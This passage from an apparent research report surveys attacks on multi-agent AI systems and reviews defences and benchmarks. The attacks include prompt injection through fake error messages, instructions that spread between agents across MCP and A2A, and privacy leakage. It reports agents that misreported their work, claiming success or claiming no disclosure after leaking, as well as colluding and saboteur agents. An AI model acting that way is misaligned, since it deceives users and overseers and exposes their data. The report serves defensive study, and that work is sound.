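The paper's rates for individual models imply somewhat higher averages, between about 49% and 77%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast with the older injections is large either way. GPT-4o never carried out the direct request, yet the false error message worked on it in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the system. The attack's format also mattered, as the three AutoGen versions ran the malicious code in only 19% to 22% of cases when the web page itself contained it.

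Some agents noticed the danger but did not prevent it. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a note that nobody should run it, and a third agent ran it. In other runs, the coding agent added warnings to the code but reported success to the coordinator, which never learned of the problem.

In these experiments every agent was honest, and the attacker controlled only a file or web page. A dishonest partner has a stronger position because it writes the status reports itself. For example, the hotel's agent could report that a booking had failed and would go through only if the assistant sent a scan of the traveller's passport. The assistant could not check whether the booking had failed.

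The rates don't apply to a hotel booking because the models date from 2024 and each system included an agent that could run any code. A travel assistant without such an agent could not lose control of its computer in this way, but it could still send the passport.

### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

A manipulated agent may pass a malicious instruction on to other agents. According to Triedman and colleagues, Lee and Tiwari found in 2024 that self-copying prompts made groups of GPT-4o agents take harmful actions in over 80% of cases. Cohen and colleagues spread a similar prompt through a simulated company's email assistants, although its success depended on how each assistant retrieved old messages.

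Newer work adds more routes of attack. Yang and colleagues describe AgentWorm, which spreads through messages, stored data and the agents' later actions. They also describe a study of how newly created agents can inherit corrupted memory and authority from the agent that started them. In CORBA, another attack they describe, agents pass on a blocked state instead of a command, so more and more of them stop working. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) demonstrates an attack that keeps a system compromised over time by poisoning one agent's memory.

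In October 2026, news reports suggested that such spread had reached working products. Antipov (2026) wrote in the headline of a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, that AI agents had learned to infect each other with commands. The report covered findings by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher. Stanciuc (2026) had covered related findings by Mohiuddin the day before in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*.

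In May 2026, Mohiuddin's preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) described attacks that enter through one agent protocol and gain powers available only through another. The following month, the same researcher's Internet-Draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), set out the steps. An agent reads a planted instruction and uses an MCP tool to contact an internal service. It then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which trusts the request because of its source. The second agent then deals with an outside company in the first agent's name.

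The draft presents this sequence as a subject for further analysis and does not measure how often it works. The flaws that organizations fixed were of a different kind, and each affected a single MCP server. Stanciuc explains that the server fetched a web address supplied by an agent without checking where it really led. Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, a French government directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang each fixed such a flaw. Google's was rated 8.0 out of 10. Mohiuddin said five US federal servers still had open findings.

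Such a flaw could be one step in a longer attack. For example, a dishonest partner could send the hotel's agent a link to a supposed invoice that leads into the hotel's private network. But the fixes are evidence of a common programming error, not of instructions spreading between companies' agents.

Whether a planted instruction spreads widely depends on how often one agent infects another with it during a session. Suppose, for illustration, that every hotel's agent deals with 300 assistants a day, each assistant deals with five hotel agents, and the instruction lasts for one day. If 1% of sessions lead to infection, one infected hotel agent infects three assistants, and together they infect 0.15 more hotel agents (3 × 5 × 0.01), so the spread dies out. At 10%, the hotel's agent infects 30 assistants, and they infect 15 more hotel agents. The spread grows when the rate is above about 2.6%.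 If the instruction survives in memory for weeks, it can spread at a much lower rate.

Existing experiments don't provide a rate for this calculation. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that test the security of multi-agent systems and found that 42 used a fixed set of agents. The other two let the system create new agents, but under one administrator. Of 21 works whose attacks would also make sense against a single agent, only six tested a single agent for comparison. Without that comparison, a high success rate may show only that the model was easy to trick even on its own.

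### Comparing each message with the original request

Unit 42 recommends "context grounding". The client records the purpose of the user's request at the start of a session, compares each of the partner's instructions with that purpose, and ends the session if the conversation moves too far from it. This would probably have stopped the share purchase, since buying shares is not part of fetching the news.

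It would have been less effective against the questions. A research agent can ask which companies the user has invested in, saying it needs this to select relevant news. The question is on topic, but answering it reveals the user's portfolio. The false error messages in Triedman and colleagues' experiments were also on topic, because the user wanted the file opened. Checking a message's topic doesn't establish whether the partner is entitled to what it asks for.

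The client can make the check stricter by asking whether the task could be finished without the requested data or tool. A news briefing does not require the user's account number, however the partner phrases the request. The check should also cover everything the partner has learned so far, since several individually acceptable questions can together reveal information the client should not share.

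Something still has to decide what the task requires, and the obvious choice is another language model. That model also reads the attacker's text and may make its own mistakes. Triedman and colleagues tried using GPT-4o mini to find successful attacks in their logs but gave up because it missed too many. A newer model would presumably do better, but a partner that gets cut off can start a new session and try a different explanation.

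Strict checks also end honest conversations. The hotel may be full and offer a room in its sister hotel, or it may need a deposit not mentioned at the start. A check based on the original request can flag either as an attempt to change the subject. Pausing to ask the traveller interrupts them but loses less than ending the session.

### Filters

A filter checks a message for signs of an attack before the model reads it. It works best on known wording, which an attacker can change. Triedman and colleagues note that in AgentDojo, a set of tests for prompt injection, attackers who included details such as the model's name or the user's name raised their success rates by 10%. Changing the method had a much larger effect in their own tests, where the older injections succeeded at most 1% of the time and false error messages succeeded 45% to 64% of the time. The models in that comparison had no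 added filter, but a filter trained on the older injections might well miss a plausible error message.

Repeated turns make small weaknesses in a filter more serious. Suppose a filter misses 5% of malicious messages, and its mistakes on different messages are independent. An attacker who can send 20 malicious messages has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95^20). If the filter also wrongly blocks 1% of honest messages, it will interrupt 18% of honest sessions of the same length. Ending a session after the first blocked message sharply reduces the attacker's chances, but every false alarm then causes a lost booking.

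Filters on outgoing messages have an advantage because the client has a copy of some of the information it must protect. It can search each reply for the system instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's account number, and block any message that contains them. This would catch word-for-word leaks, such as those a careless model produces, but not a summary or translation, which a persistent partner could request.

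Yang and colleagues also describe SAIGuard, which predicts how a message would change the receiving agent's state and can block the message before it reaches the agent or enters the stored history.

### Fixed formats and separate readers

The hotel's agent could send its offer as a form with fields for dates, price, room type and refund terms, and the assistant's software could check each field as an ordinary website does. A price field that accepts only numbers can't contain an instruction to buy shares, so this defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

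The hotel can still lie in every field. The format also has no place for anything its designers did not foresee, such as a question about wheelchair access. A comments field would allow such questions, but the attacker could use it too. Formats therefore suit bookings and payments better than research, where the result is itself free text.

For text that somebody has to read, the client can separate the model that reads it from the component that chooses actions. In the hotel booking, this could work as follows:

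1. A planning model reads only the traveller's request and writes a plan: get two offers, choose the cheapest refundable room under $600, and ask for approval.
2. A reading model without any tools reads the hotel's messages and extracts the price, dates and refund terms.
3. Ordinary software checks that each value has the right form and lies within the permitted range.
4. The software follows the plan using those values, and the planning model never sees the hotel's own words.

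A malicious message could still trick the reading model, but this would cause a wrong price or date, not a new action. The hotel's agent could also influence which part of the plan the software follows, for example by claiming that no refundable rooms are left, but the software could still make only the choices that the plan already contains.

The separation has to cover what the agents read as well as the order in which they act. In one version of AutoGen, the agents took turns in a fixed order that no message could change, yet attacks using false error messages succeeded in 58% of runs. Each agent still read the hostile text and could act on it.

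A fixed plan makes the assistant less flexible. Triedman and colleagues point out that multi-agent systems are useful largely because they can try another approach when something fails, and an assistant with a fixed plan can't do that on its own. If the hotel asks for something outside the plan, the software can return a standard code such as "extra payment requested" and let the traveller decide, but the assistant saves less work the more often this happens.

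Some limits work however persuasive an attacker's message is, because they don't depend on judging text. To deal with the web-address flaw, Syed recommends that a server check the IP address at the moment it connects, because an attacker can change which address a domain name points to after an earlier check. The server should also not follow redirects by default, and the operating system should block connections the server does not need.

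Yang and colleagues warn that blocking one route doesn't protect a system if another stays open. Their example is Maris, a program that checks messages and tool calls against written policies but protects only the traffic that passes through it. An assistant that checks the hotel's messages but not their attachments has the same problem.

There is little direct evidence on how well these defences work between companies, or on how many honest tasks they block. Unit 42 reports no tests of its recommendations, and Triedman and colleagues leave to future work whether existing defences stop false error messages and how much they would interfere with useful tasks. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) found 3.9 times as much research on attacks as on defences among 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. The best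 case for separation therefore rests on its design, which removes the attacker's means of choosing an action, whereas topic checks and filters have to block every attempt by an attacker who can keep trying.

### Confirmation that the model cannot influence

Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence for sensitive actions, provided the approval request bypasses the model. A user who had asked only for news would probably be surprised to see a confirmation form for buying 10 shares, and refuse.

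A patient attacker could wait until the user expects the confirmation request. For example, a user might ask for research on three companies, planning to buy shares in the best one. The research assistant can favour the company its owner profits from, and the user will then be asked to confirm a purchase they expect. Every detail on the form will be correct, so another confirmation would not expose the bias. The user needs a second source of research to catch it.

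Unit 42 also suggests showing users the agent's activity as it happens, including its tool calls and the instructions it receives from other agents. A user might have noticed the purchase this way, since it involved only four steps. Someone who wants a news briefing is less likely to read 17 entries of technical conversation and notice that the questions have become too personal.

Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions would not have prevented the leak either, unless the software treated every answer to the research assistant as sensitive. The user would then have had to approve a series of replies, most of which looked reasonable on their own.

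## How does private information leak through ordinary exchanges?

Unit 42's malicious research assistant collected the user's data on purpose, but an honest partner can receive just as much without trying. Suppose the hotel's agent asks when the guest will arrive, and the traveller's assistant answers, "Around nine, after the appointment at the kidney clinic." The question was reasonable, but the assistant had found the appointment in the traveller's calendar and mentioned it to explain the late hour.

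End-to-end encryption can't prevent an assistant from leaking private information to a hotel's agent, because that agent is the intended recipient of the message. Access tokens can't prevent it either, because the assistant needs no token to add private details to its own reply.

### When is a disclosure proper?

A fixed list of secrets would be a poor guide for the assistant, because whether it should share information depends on the context. Few people would want strangers to have their passport number, yet many hotels have to record it at check-in. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's test of contextual integrity is more useful. As *Capable but Careless* (2026) summarises it, information shared in one context comes with norms about who may receive it, in what form and for what purpose, and a privacy violation is a breach of those norms. It also matters whom the information is about. The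 traveller may choose to tell a hotel about their own illness, but a colleague whose illness is mentioned in the traveller's calendar has not made that choice.

For the hotel booking, the test might give these answers:

| Information | Proper disclosure | Improper disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The assistant keeps the $600 limit to itself and uses it to compare offers | The hotel learns the limit before it has named a price |
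| Passport number | The hotel receives it for check-in, where the law requires a record | Every hotel that quotes a price receives it, or the payment agent does |
| Illness | The hotel learns that the guest needs a room near the lift | The hotel learns the diagnosis |
| Calendar | The hotel learns the arrival time | The hotel learns whom the guest is meeting, or that a colleague is in hospital |

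People will disagree about some of these entries. In the original booking, the assistant asked for a room under $600, which saved a round of messages but also told the hotel how much it could charge. Some travellers would accept that in return for a quicker answer.

The illness row shows why the assistant often has to rewrite information instead of just sending or withholding it. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) divides a user's data into facts unrelated to the task, related facts that the partner doesn't need (such as the dates of past trips), and facts that the partner needs in less detail. In one example, a couple writes in an email about buying a home that they want two or three bedrooms because they hope to have children. The estate agent needs only the number of bedrooms, but both facts are in the same line of the email, so a filter that passes or blocks whole documents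 can't separate them. In the paper's experiments, a hostile partner's attempts to extract private data succeeded in 37% to 88% of cases, depending on the model.

### How the information gets out

The simplest leak is a direct answer to a question. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reports that Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed to a sale, gave the buyer his home address, and replied "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer turned up late at night. The buyer was a person, but a buyer's agent could have received the same answer. A buyer collecting an item needs the address, but only after the seller has agreed to the visit, so a rule that classed addresses as either secret or public would have missed the mistake.

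In another story from September 2026, a user on X described asking a personal agent to get a Netflix code from a sister's agent. Hylak (2026) reproduces the post, which had more than a million views, in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* The post doesn't say whether the sister's agent sent the code, so it shows what people ask their agents to do but isn't evidence of a leak. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that sharing credentials between people or agents creates gaps in accountability. If both siblings' agents use one login, the service can't tell which agent acted.

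An agent can also disclose too much when it describes a task to another agent. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent that had to verify something. Agents have an incentive to overshare because the task may fail if they leave out a detail the other agent needs, whereas an unnecessary page of history usually causes no visible problem. In the hotel booking, the assistant might forward its whole conversation with the traveller when the hotel needs only two dates and a room type.

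Several harmless answers can add up to a private fact, as when the answers to questions about pets, family and invoices revealed an empty house. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) mentions research on this "mosaic effect", in which an observer pieces together a company's private facts from a research agent's outside searches.

An agent's choices can reveal information too. *AgentTell* (2026) studied agents that use a web browser, and found that opening the help page for one subscription plan reveals which plan the user has. The agents were more careful in other situations, such as when a form had an option to import details from the user's health provider, where they typed the details in by hand in 88.1% of sessions. But in 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal details or account information. Users therefore can't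 rely on an agent's report of what it revealed.

An agent can leak private information by storing it during one task and sharing it during another. The traveller may mention an illness while planning a family holiday, and the assistant may store it as a useful preference. Two weeks later, while booking a business trip, the assistant may tell the employer's travel agent about the illness. Yang and colleagues note that summaries and plans can leak information in the same way, because agents derive them from earlier conversations and reuse them later.

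Logs expose the information to people who have no part in the booking, such as technical staff and outside contractors. El Yagoubi and colleagues checked 100 tasks per model and found that agents sent unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of them. Such data appeared in the logs even more often, because the logs also included the model's written reasoning. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it reached tools in 74% of tasks and logs in 85%.

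Finally, one customer's data can appear in another's session. The hotel's agent serves many guests from the same database. Hylak explains that developers normally prevent this by limiting every database query to the current user's records, in code the agent can't change. If a developer forgets this limit, or keeps notes about all guests in one shared memory, the agent may answer one guest with another's details. Session flaws can have the same result, as when MCP's Python software accepted any logged-in caller who had the right session identifier.

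*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for systems that several users share. It labels each piece of information by whether it is appropriate to the task and by which users may have access to it. Both labels are necessary because a hotel's agent, for example, may use a guest's room number to deliver luggage but should not give that number to another guest.

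### What the benchmarks measured

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) tested groups of three to seven agents on 200 tasks, such as agreeing on how to connect a large amount of renewable energy to a power grid. Each agent negotiated for a different person or organisation and had private facts that affected the outcome, so it couldn't ignore them. For example, one official wanted a quick deal because of a secret data centre project.

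The agents had up to ten rounds to agree. GPT-5 then read the whole transcript, including private messages between agents, and judged whether a reader could infer each private fact fully or partly. In one version of the negotiations, the researchers told the agents which facts to keep private and the penalty for disclosing them. In the other, the agents had to work out for themselves what was sensitive. The table shows the share of private facts that leaked, with full disclosures in brackets.

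| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% (10.1%) | 25.0% (5.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% (10.5%) | 31.6% (10.1%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% (11.5%) | 32.5% (10.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% (11.0%) | 50.7% (10.2%) |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% (12.6%) | 56.0% (8.0%) |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate with the instruction, but the correct figure is 25.0%.)

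Most of the leaks were hints. A hint can still be costly in a negotiation, since a hotel can guess that it can raise the price without knowing the exact budget. But the tasks were much harder than booking a hotel. GPT-4 reached agreement most often, but in only 13.5% of cases without the instruction, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never did.

An earlier version of the benchmark, also called *MAGPIE* (2025), had 158 tasks. When 10% or less of the private information leaked, the agents met only 6.3% of the requirements, compared with 29.7% overall. This doesn't prove that keeping secrets caused the failures, because agents that contribute little to a discussion will leak less and agree on less.

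In AgentLeak, El Yagoubi and colleagues tested agents on 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and company administration. A typical task gave the agents access to 29 sensitive fields, of which they needed three. One agent coordinated the work and delegated part of it to another. The researchers inspected the final answer, the messages between the two agents, and the agents' shared memory, and counted a leak if at least one unneeded field appeared.

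| Model | Leak in the final answer | Leak in messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% |

When one agent did the same tasks alone, 43.2% of its final answers leaked private data. With two agents, the final answers leaked less, but private data appeared in the messages between them instead. These messages leaked data in 69.3% of the runs that had no attacker, so attacks were not the main cause.

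In 41.7% of the runs El Yagoubi and colleagues tested, the final answer was clean but something leaked internally. Leaks of any kind occurred in 68.9% of runs, so checking only final answers would have missed about three in five of the runs with a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues write that such a check misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs.

Both agents belonged to the same system, so these leaks shared data internally without need but may not have exposed anything to outsiders. If the hotel's agent sent a similar message to the payment company, the data would cross a trust boundary. AgentLeak didn't test whether a model writes more carefully to another company's agent.

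Sharma and colleagues came closer to that situation by giving each of two agents a different user's memories. They invented ten people, with an average of 147 personal facts each, and 49 situations, such as writing to a landlord or a psychiatrist. They used GPT-5 to judge which facts were suitable to share in each situation, and a smaller model to check every message for personal facts. The seven models that started the conversations were Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

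In six-turn conversations, Llama 3.1 8B disclosed 0.9% of the unsuitable facts but only 25.7% of those the task required. Qwen3 4B Thinking disclosed 4.0% of the unsuitable facts and 40.5% of the required ones. Of the seven models, those that shared more of the required facts generally leaked more too. The leak rates look low next to those in AgentLeak because they are percentages of facts rather than of conversations. If 100 of a person's 147 facts are unsuitable for a landlord, a 4% rate means the landlord learns four of them.

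None of these three benchmarks tested a model released in 2026, so their percentages are a poor guide to current products. It is also hard to predict whether stronger models leak less, because GPT-5 leaked the least in MAGPIE, but Gomaa and colleagues found that stronger models leaked more to a hostile partner. The general pattern of leakage will probably outlast the specific percentages, because a more capable model still has to decide what its partner needs and often has access to more data. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tests agents more realistically, on tasks that involve many tool calls across several applications.

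### Does a longer conversation leak more?

Suppose each of 20 turns has an independent 2% chance of a leak. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%.

A model that seems safe in a test of single replies could therefore leak in a third of long sessions.

Leaks in the same session are probably not independent, because they often have a common cause. An assistant that copies calendar entries into its answers may do so in every turn, while a more careful one may never do it. If the chance of a leak averages 2% per turn, the chance of at least one leak in a 20-turn session must be between 2% and 40%. It is 2%, however long the session, if 2% of sessions have an assistant that leaks in every turn and the rest never leak. It is 40% (20 × 2%) if no session has more than one leak.

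Sharma and colleagues' results are also evidence against the assumption that each turn carries the same independent risk of a leak. Without a privacy instruction, Qwen3 4B Thinking disclosed 1.6% of the facts unsuitable to share in one-turn conversations and 4.9% in six-turn conversations. Under that assumption, the six-turn figure would have been about 9%. The rate rose only from 0.55% to 0.77% for Llama 3.1 8B and stayed at 2.4% for Qwen3 8B Thinking. (One table in the paper prints these percentages ten times too high.) The paper's claim that leakage rises up to threefold with length is therefore true of only one of the three models compared.

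Most models leaked more in the first turn or two than later, perhaps because the sender explains the task then. In MAGPIE, GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 had also leaked much of their private information by the second or third round, though GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick tended to leak later. The opening message therefore deserves particular care. It is also the easiest to check, because the assistant can prepare it before the partner asks anything.

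Counting the turns that leak also misses the mosaic effect, and a longer conversation gives the partner more harmless answers to combine.

### Which remedies work?

The easiest remedy is to instruct agents to protect private information. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), personal assistants leaked a secret in 15.80% of conversations without such an instruction and 5.12% with one. The effect varies widely. In Sharma and colleagues' six-turn conversations, an instruction cut Qwen3 4B Thinking's rate from 4.9% to 2.8% but made no real difference to Llama 3.1 8B. In AgentLeak, an instruction reduced leaks in final answers from 48% to 19% on a set of especially demanding tasks, but leaks in messages and memory fell only from 31% to 29%.

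Keeping unnecessary data away from the model is safer. Ordinary software can pass only the dates, the number of guests and the room type to the model that contacts the hotel. AirGapAgent, a 2024 design that Sharma and colleagues describe, limits the model's data in this way. The model can't reveal the traveller's calendar, whatever the hotel's agent asks, because it never received it. But it must also go back to the traveller to answer legitimate questions that nobody foresaw, such as whether the guest can manage stairs.

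Redaction leaves the data with the model but removes sensitive parts from each message before it is sent. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested this on 120 tasks. Leaks in messages and memory fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the extra failures came in tasks where the agents legitimately needed to share data. When they banned all sharing of sensitive data between agents in 50 other tasks, task success fell to between 35% and 65%.

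A loss of 4.7 percentage points seems acceptable to protect medical records, though with so few tasks the true loss could be about 1 to 8 points. A real assistant would probably do worse. The researchers gave the redaction software a list of all the sensitive fields and the ones each task required, which a real assistant would have to work out for itself. It would also have to recognise paraphrases, which made up 82% of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues classified. For example, a model might leave out a diagnosis code but write that the patient is being treated for diabetes.

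Redaction must also happen before a message is sent. A filter on final answers reduced leaks in those answers from 48% to 1% but did not stop leaks in messages between agents.

Using a separate context for each task keeps details of the family holiday out of the business trip. Hylak suggests extending this to separate agents, so that an agent for mental health could know a lot about its user but have no way to message the user's colleagues. With this separation, the traveller has to repeat some preferences or choose which ones to copy. But separation doesn't prevent leaks within a task. The clinic appointment affects the arrival time, so it would probably be in the context for the business trip and could still end up in the reply.

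Software outside the model can enforce rules about particular pieces of information. For instance, it could release the passport number only to a hotel with a confirmed booking. The model would write a placeholder, and the software would insert the number in the correct field. *1Password Lets AI Agents Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a similar approach to passwords. These rules still apply if the model misjudges a request, but they work best for exact values, because software can recognise a passport number much more easily than a remark that the guest tires quickly.

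Hylak doubts that rules outside the model can cover ordinary conversation. A roommate's agent should be able to find out whether Hylak has recently bought dish soap, but not what Hylak's most embarrassing purchase was. Answering either question requires access to the same order history. Hylak expects that constant permission requests would cause approval fatigue and lead people to turn them off, and predicts that models will have to learn social norms instead.

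A narrower tool that only answered yes or no about one household product would solve this particular problem, because it would never reveal the rest of the history. But developers can't build a tool for every question a roommate might ask, so models will have to judge what to reveal in response to some of them, and the benchmarks show they often judge badly. It therefore makes sense to use fixed rules for the most damaging information and leave only the remaining decisions to the model.

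*PrivacyFlow* (2026) presents a design that applies contextual integrity while the agent is planning, before it carries out any step. Before anything is sent, this can catch a task description that includes more information than the task needs. The assistant still needs to check each reply as well, because it can't predict every question from the hotel when it plans.

Purpose and expiry labels apply after the data has arrived. The assistant could use the purpose and expiry fields in Chapman's encrypted messages to label the passport number "for check-in only, delete after departure". An honest hotel could then automatically keep the number out of its marketing agent's context. But the label works only if the receiver honours it. Even an honest hotel may lose the label by accident, because the purpose of a piece of information can disappear when an agent summarises or translates it, as Yang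 and colleagues point out.

Protected hardware can make such promises easier to check. It keeps a program's memory encrypted while the program runs, so the company that hosts the hotel's agent can't read the guest's data there. It also supports attestation, which could show the assistant that the hotel runs software that deletes passport numbers on time. But the hardware doesn't limit what the assistant tells the hotel's agent, and it can't delete copies the program has already sent elsewhere, such as to the hotel's ordinary reservation system.

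## How can a session be tested, monitored and repaired?

No single defence covers every attack on a session, so a company that runs an agent has to test whether its combination of defences works. It also needs records that show what went wrong when a defence fails, and a way to repair the damage.

### What a fair test has to state

Suppose testers report that a malicious hotel agent obtained the traveller's home address in 60% of trials. The figure means little unless they state the attacker's position and powers. An attacker who runs the hotel's agent and knows the assistant's hidden instructions has a much easier job than one who only runs the agent. The testers also have to name the security property they tested, because sending the address may be a leak before the booking but a normal part of the invoice after it. They should also give the number of turns, since an attacker with 20 turns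 will usually do better than an attacker with one.

The developers also need a comparison without the interaction. They can put the attacker's text on a web page and have the assistant read it while working alone. If the assistant gives away the address in 58% of trials, the conversation adds almost nothing, and the developers should change how the assistant handles any outside text. If it gives away the address in only 5% of trials, the session itself is probably the problem.

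Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attack. Some work as well on a lone agent as on a group. Others work on a lone agent but succeed more often, or do more damage, in a group. Some appear only when several messages or agents combine. A few, such as secret collusion, require more than one agent. To test for collusion, researchers can keep all the agents and change one connection, for example by blocking messages between two suspected agents.

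Yang and colleagues also describe each attack as a path. The path starts outside the system, at a user's interface, inside an agent, or in shared infrastructure such as a router. It then passes through one or more interactions, such as a message, a stored memory or the use of delegated authority, and ends in a specific harm. In the hotel booking, a former guest might post a malicious review. The hotel's agent reads it, stores a summary, and later asks the payment agent to charge for an extra the traveller never ordered. A tester who checks only the final charge will learn that the attack worked but not which step to fix.

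Their description of a defence has five parts. The table applies it to a program that compares each charge with the traveller's approval.

| Part | Question | Answer for the charge check |
|---|---|---|
| Path target | Which attack path does it interrupt? | Any path that ends in an unapproved charge |
| Observation | What can it see? | The amount, the recipient and the approval, but not the conversation |
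| Intervention | What can it change, and when? | It can refuse a charge before money moves |
| Trust boundary | What must remain trustworthy? | The program and the server that issued the approval |
| Recovery | What can still be repaired if it fails? | The hotel can refund the charge |

The check does nothing for a leaked address, which lies on a different path.

Few published evaluations meet this standard. Of the 44 that Yang and colleagues examined, 42 tested an attack or failure, but only 16 also tested a defence. In 36 of the 44, at least one attack had no meaningful single-agent version, but only 12 of those 36 varied the relation between agents that might have caused the problem. Eighteen of the 44 gave the exact number of agents.

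Thirteen of the works calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different things. Suppose a hotel's agent sends ten malicious messages in each of 100 sessions, and exactly one message works in each of 60 sessions and none work in the rest. The success rate is 60% per session but 6% per message.

General agent benchmarks cover sessions even less. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), none of 25 benchmark papers tested messages between agents, and only one tested persistent memory. A benchmark that clears the context after each task can't detect an instruction that an attacker plants during one task to take effect in a later one. Hossain and colleagues rated 85 papers on four aspects of quality, and real-world applicability scored lowest, at 2.9 out of 5.

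### Testing the protocols

*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compares A2A with CORAL and ACP. CORAL passes messages through a central server and settles payments on a blockchain. ACP, a competitor of A2A, merged into it in August 2025. The paper checks each protocol for 14 weaknesses, but the kind of evidence differs by protocol.

In each of 50 attack trials, CORAL's official server let in a listener that had a valid session identifier but the wrong key, and another that used an invented agent name. It also let one client open 20 sessions and 20 connections in quick succession. However, it rejected every forged or replayed message, and data from one session never appeared in another.

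The simulation of ACP deliberately checked only some of the signatures, because ACP makes these checks optional. The attacker could alter and replay messages and obtain made-up passport numbers. These results show what can happen when an operator leaves a protection off, but not how many operators do so. The verdicts on ACP's access control and its resistance to floods of requests were based on documents, not on the simulation.

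They did not run A2A at all. They judged it from published literature, months before the text of version 1.0 was final.

Louck and colleagues combine the verdicts into an exposure score, with one point for a confirmed weakness and half a point for a partial one. A2A scores 12, ACP 9 and CORAL 7. This ranking is unreliable because a reviewer can call a protocol vulnerable based on documents alone, without making an attack work. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. The detailed table lists four confirmed and seven theoretical weaknesses for CORAL, but the score is based on five confirmed and four partial ones.

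The individual findings about CORAL's server are more useful, and they suggest a further attack. The server rejects forged messages that don't belong to an open connection, but an attacker with a stolen session identifier can open one. Louck and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether an attacker could complete the attack by opening a connection this way and then sending forged messages through it.

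In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws in A2A's written rules that would remain even if every developer followed them exactly. They used a language model to help turn 929 statements from the specification into a diagram of 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched the diagram for such flaws. Expert reviewers confirmed 73.3% of the reported flaws. A language model that worked from the specification without the diagram found no confirmed flaws. This method can find a missing rule but not a programming error like those in CORAL's server, so a company also needs to test its software.

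### Testing messages between agents

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) placed dishonest agents inside teams of four. The benchmark contains 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks from news, education, finance, healthcare and law. Only three of its six types of attack come from other agents: a saboteur that gives wrong or meaningless answers, agents that collude, and two agents with similar jobs that contradict each other. The other three put malicious text into the user's request or a tool's output. In one of these, which the paper calls "impersonation", the request includes a false claim, such as that it came from an administrator, but no impostor joins the session.

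The table gives success rates in the AutoGen framework, averaged over the ten models in the paper's results.

| Attack | Central coordinator | Agents act in fixed order | Agents choose who acts next |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of authority in the request | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| One saboteur | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Colluding agents | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Contradicting agents | 10% | 23% | 14% |

The low rates for collusion are only weakly reassuring. Kavathekar and colleagues report several cases in which one colluding agent completed its malicious task but the other failed, which lowered the score. All the agents in a team belonged to one system, and the models tested are now old.

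A malicious message can also succeed at first but have no further effect because a later agent ignores or checks it. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 975 pairs of tasks. Both versions of a task had the same goal, agents, tools and starting data, but in one version a legitimate participant changed something it controlled, such as its own description or an answer.

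The researchers ran the tasks over A2A, the decentralised Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the centrally run Bot Coordination Service (BCS), which comes from Ant Group, where several of them work. They counted how often the change had its immediate effect, such as selecting the wrong agent, and how often that effect caused a harmful decision or action. The ranges below cover three models, including GPT-5.6 Terra.

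| Attack | Immediate success | Harm after immediate success |
|---|---|---|
| All types over A2A, on average | 97.6–99.9% | 82.8–85.5% |
| An answer over ANP that claims authority its sender lacks | 89.1–97.3% | 7.1–19.4% |
| A changed route over BCS | 48.3–66.7% | 100% |

A test that measured only immediate success would have ranked the last two attacks in the wrong order. The false claim of authority nearly always reached the next agent but caused harm in only about 7% to 18% of all runs. The changed route took effect less often but caused harm whenever it did.

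This design isolates the effect of the attack but not the effect of the interaction between agents, because the researchers did not give the same bad input to a single agent working alone. The same model ran the agents and judged some of the outcomes, so its judgments may repeat the agents' mistakes.

Liu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks whether information is authorized for its proposed use. For example, it can let an agent read a result but not treat it as approval for a payment. On financial tasks, the guard reduced immediate attack success from 86.1% to 53.8%. Among the attacks that still succeeded, the share that caused harm fell from 65.5% to 31.2%. The share of task pairs in which both versions ran to the end fell from about 99.8% to 95.1%, and it fell to 76.7% in the worst group.

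### What logs can show

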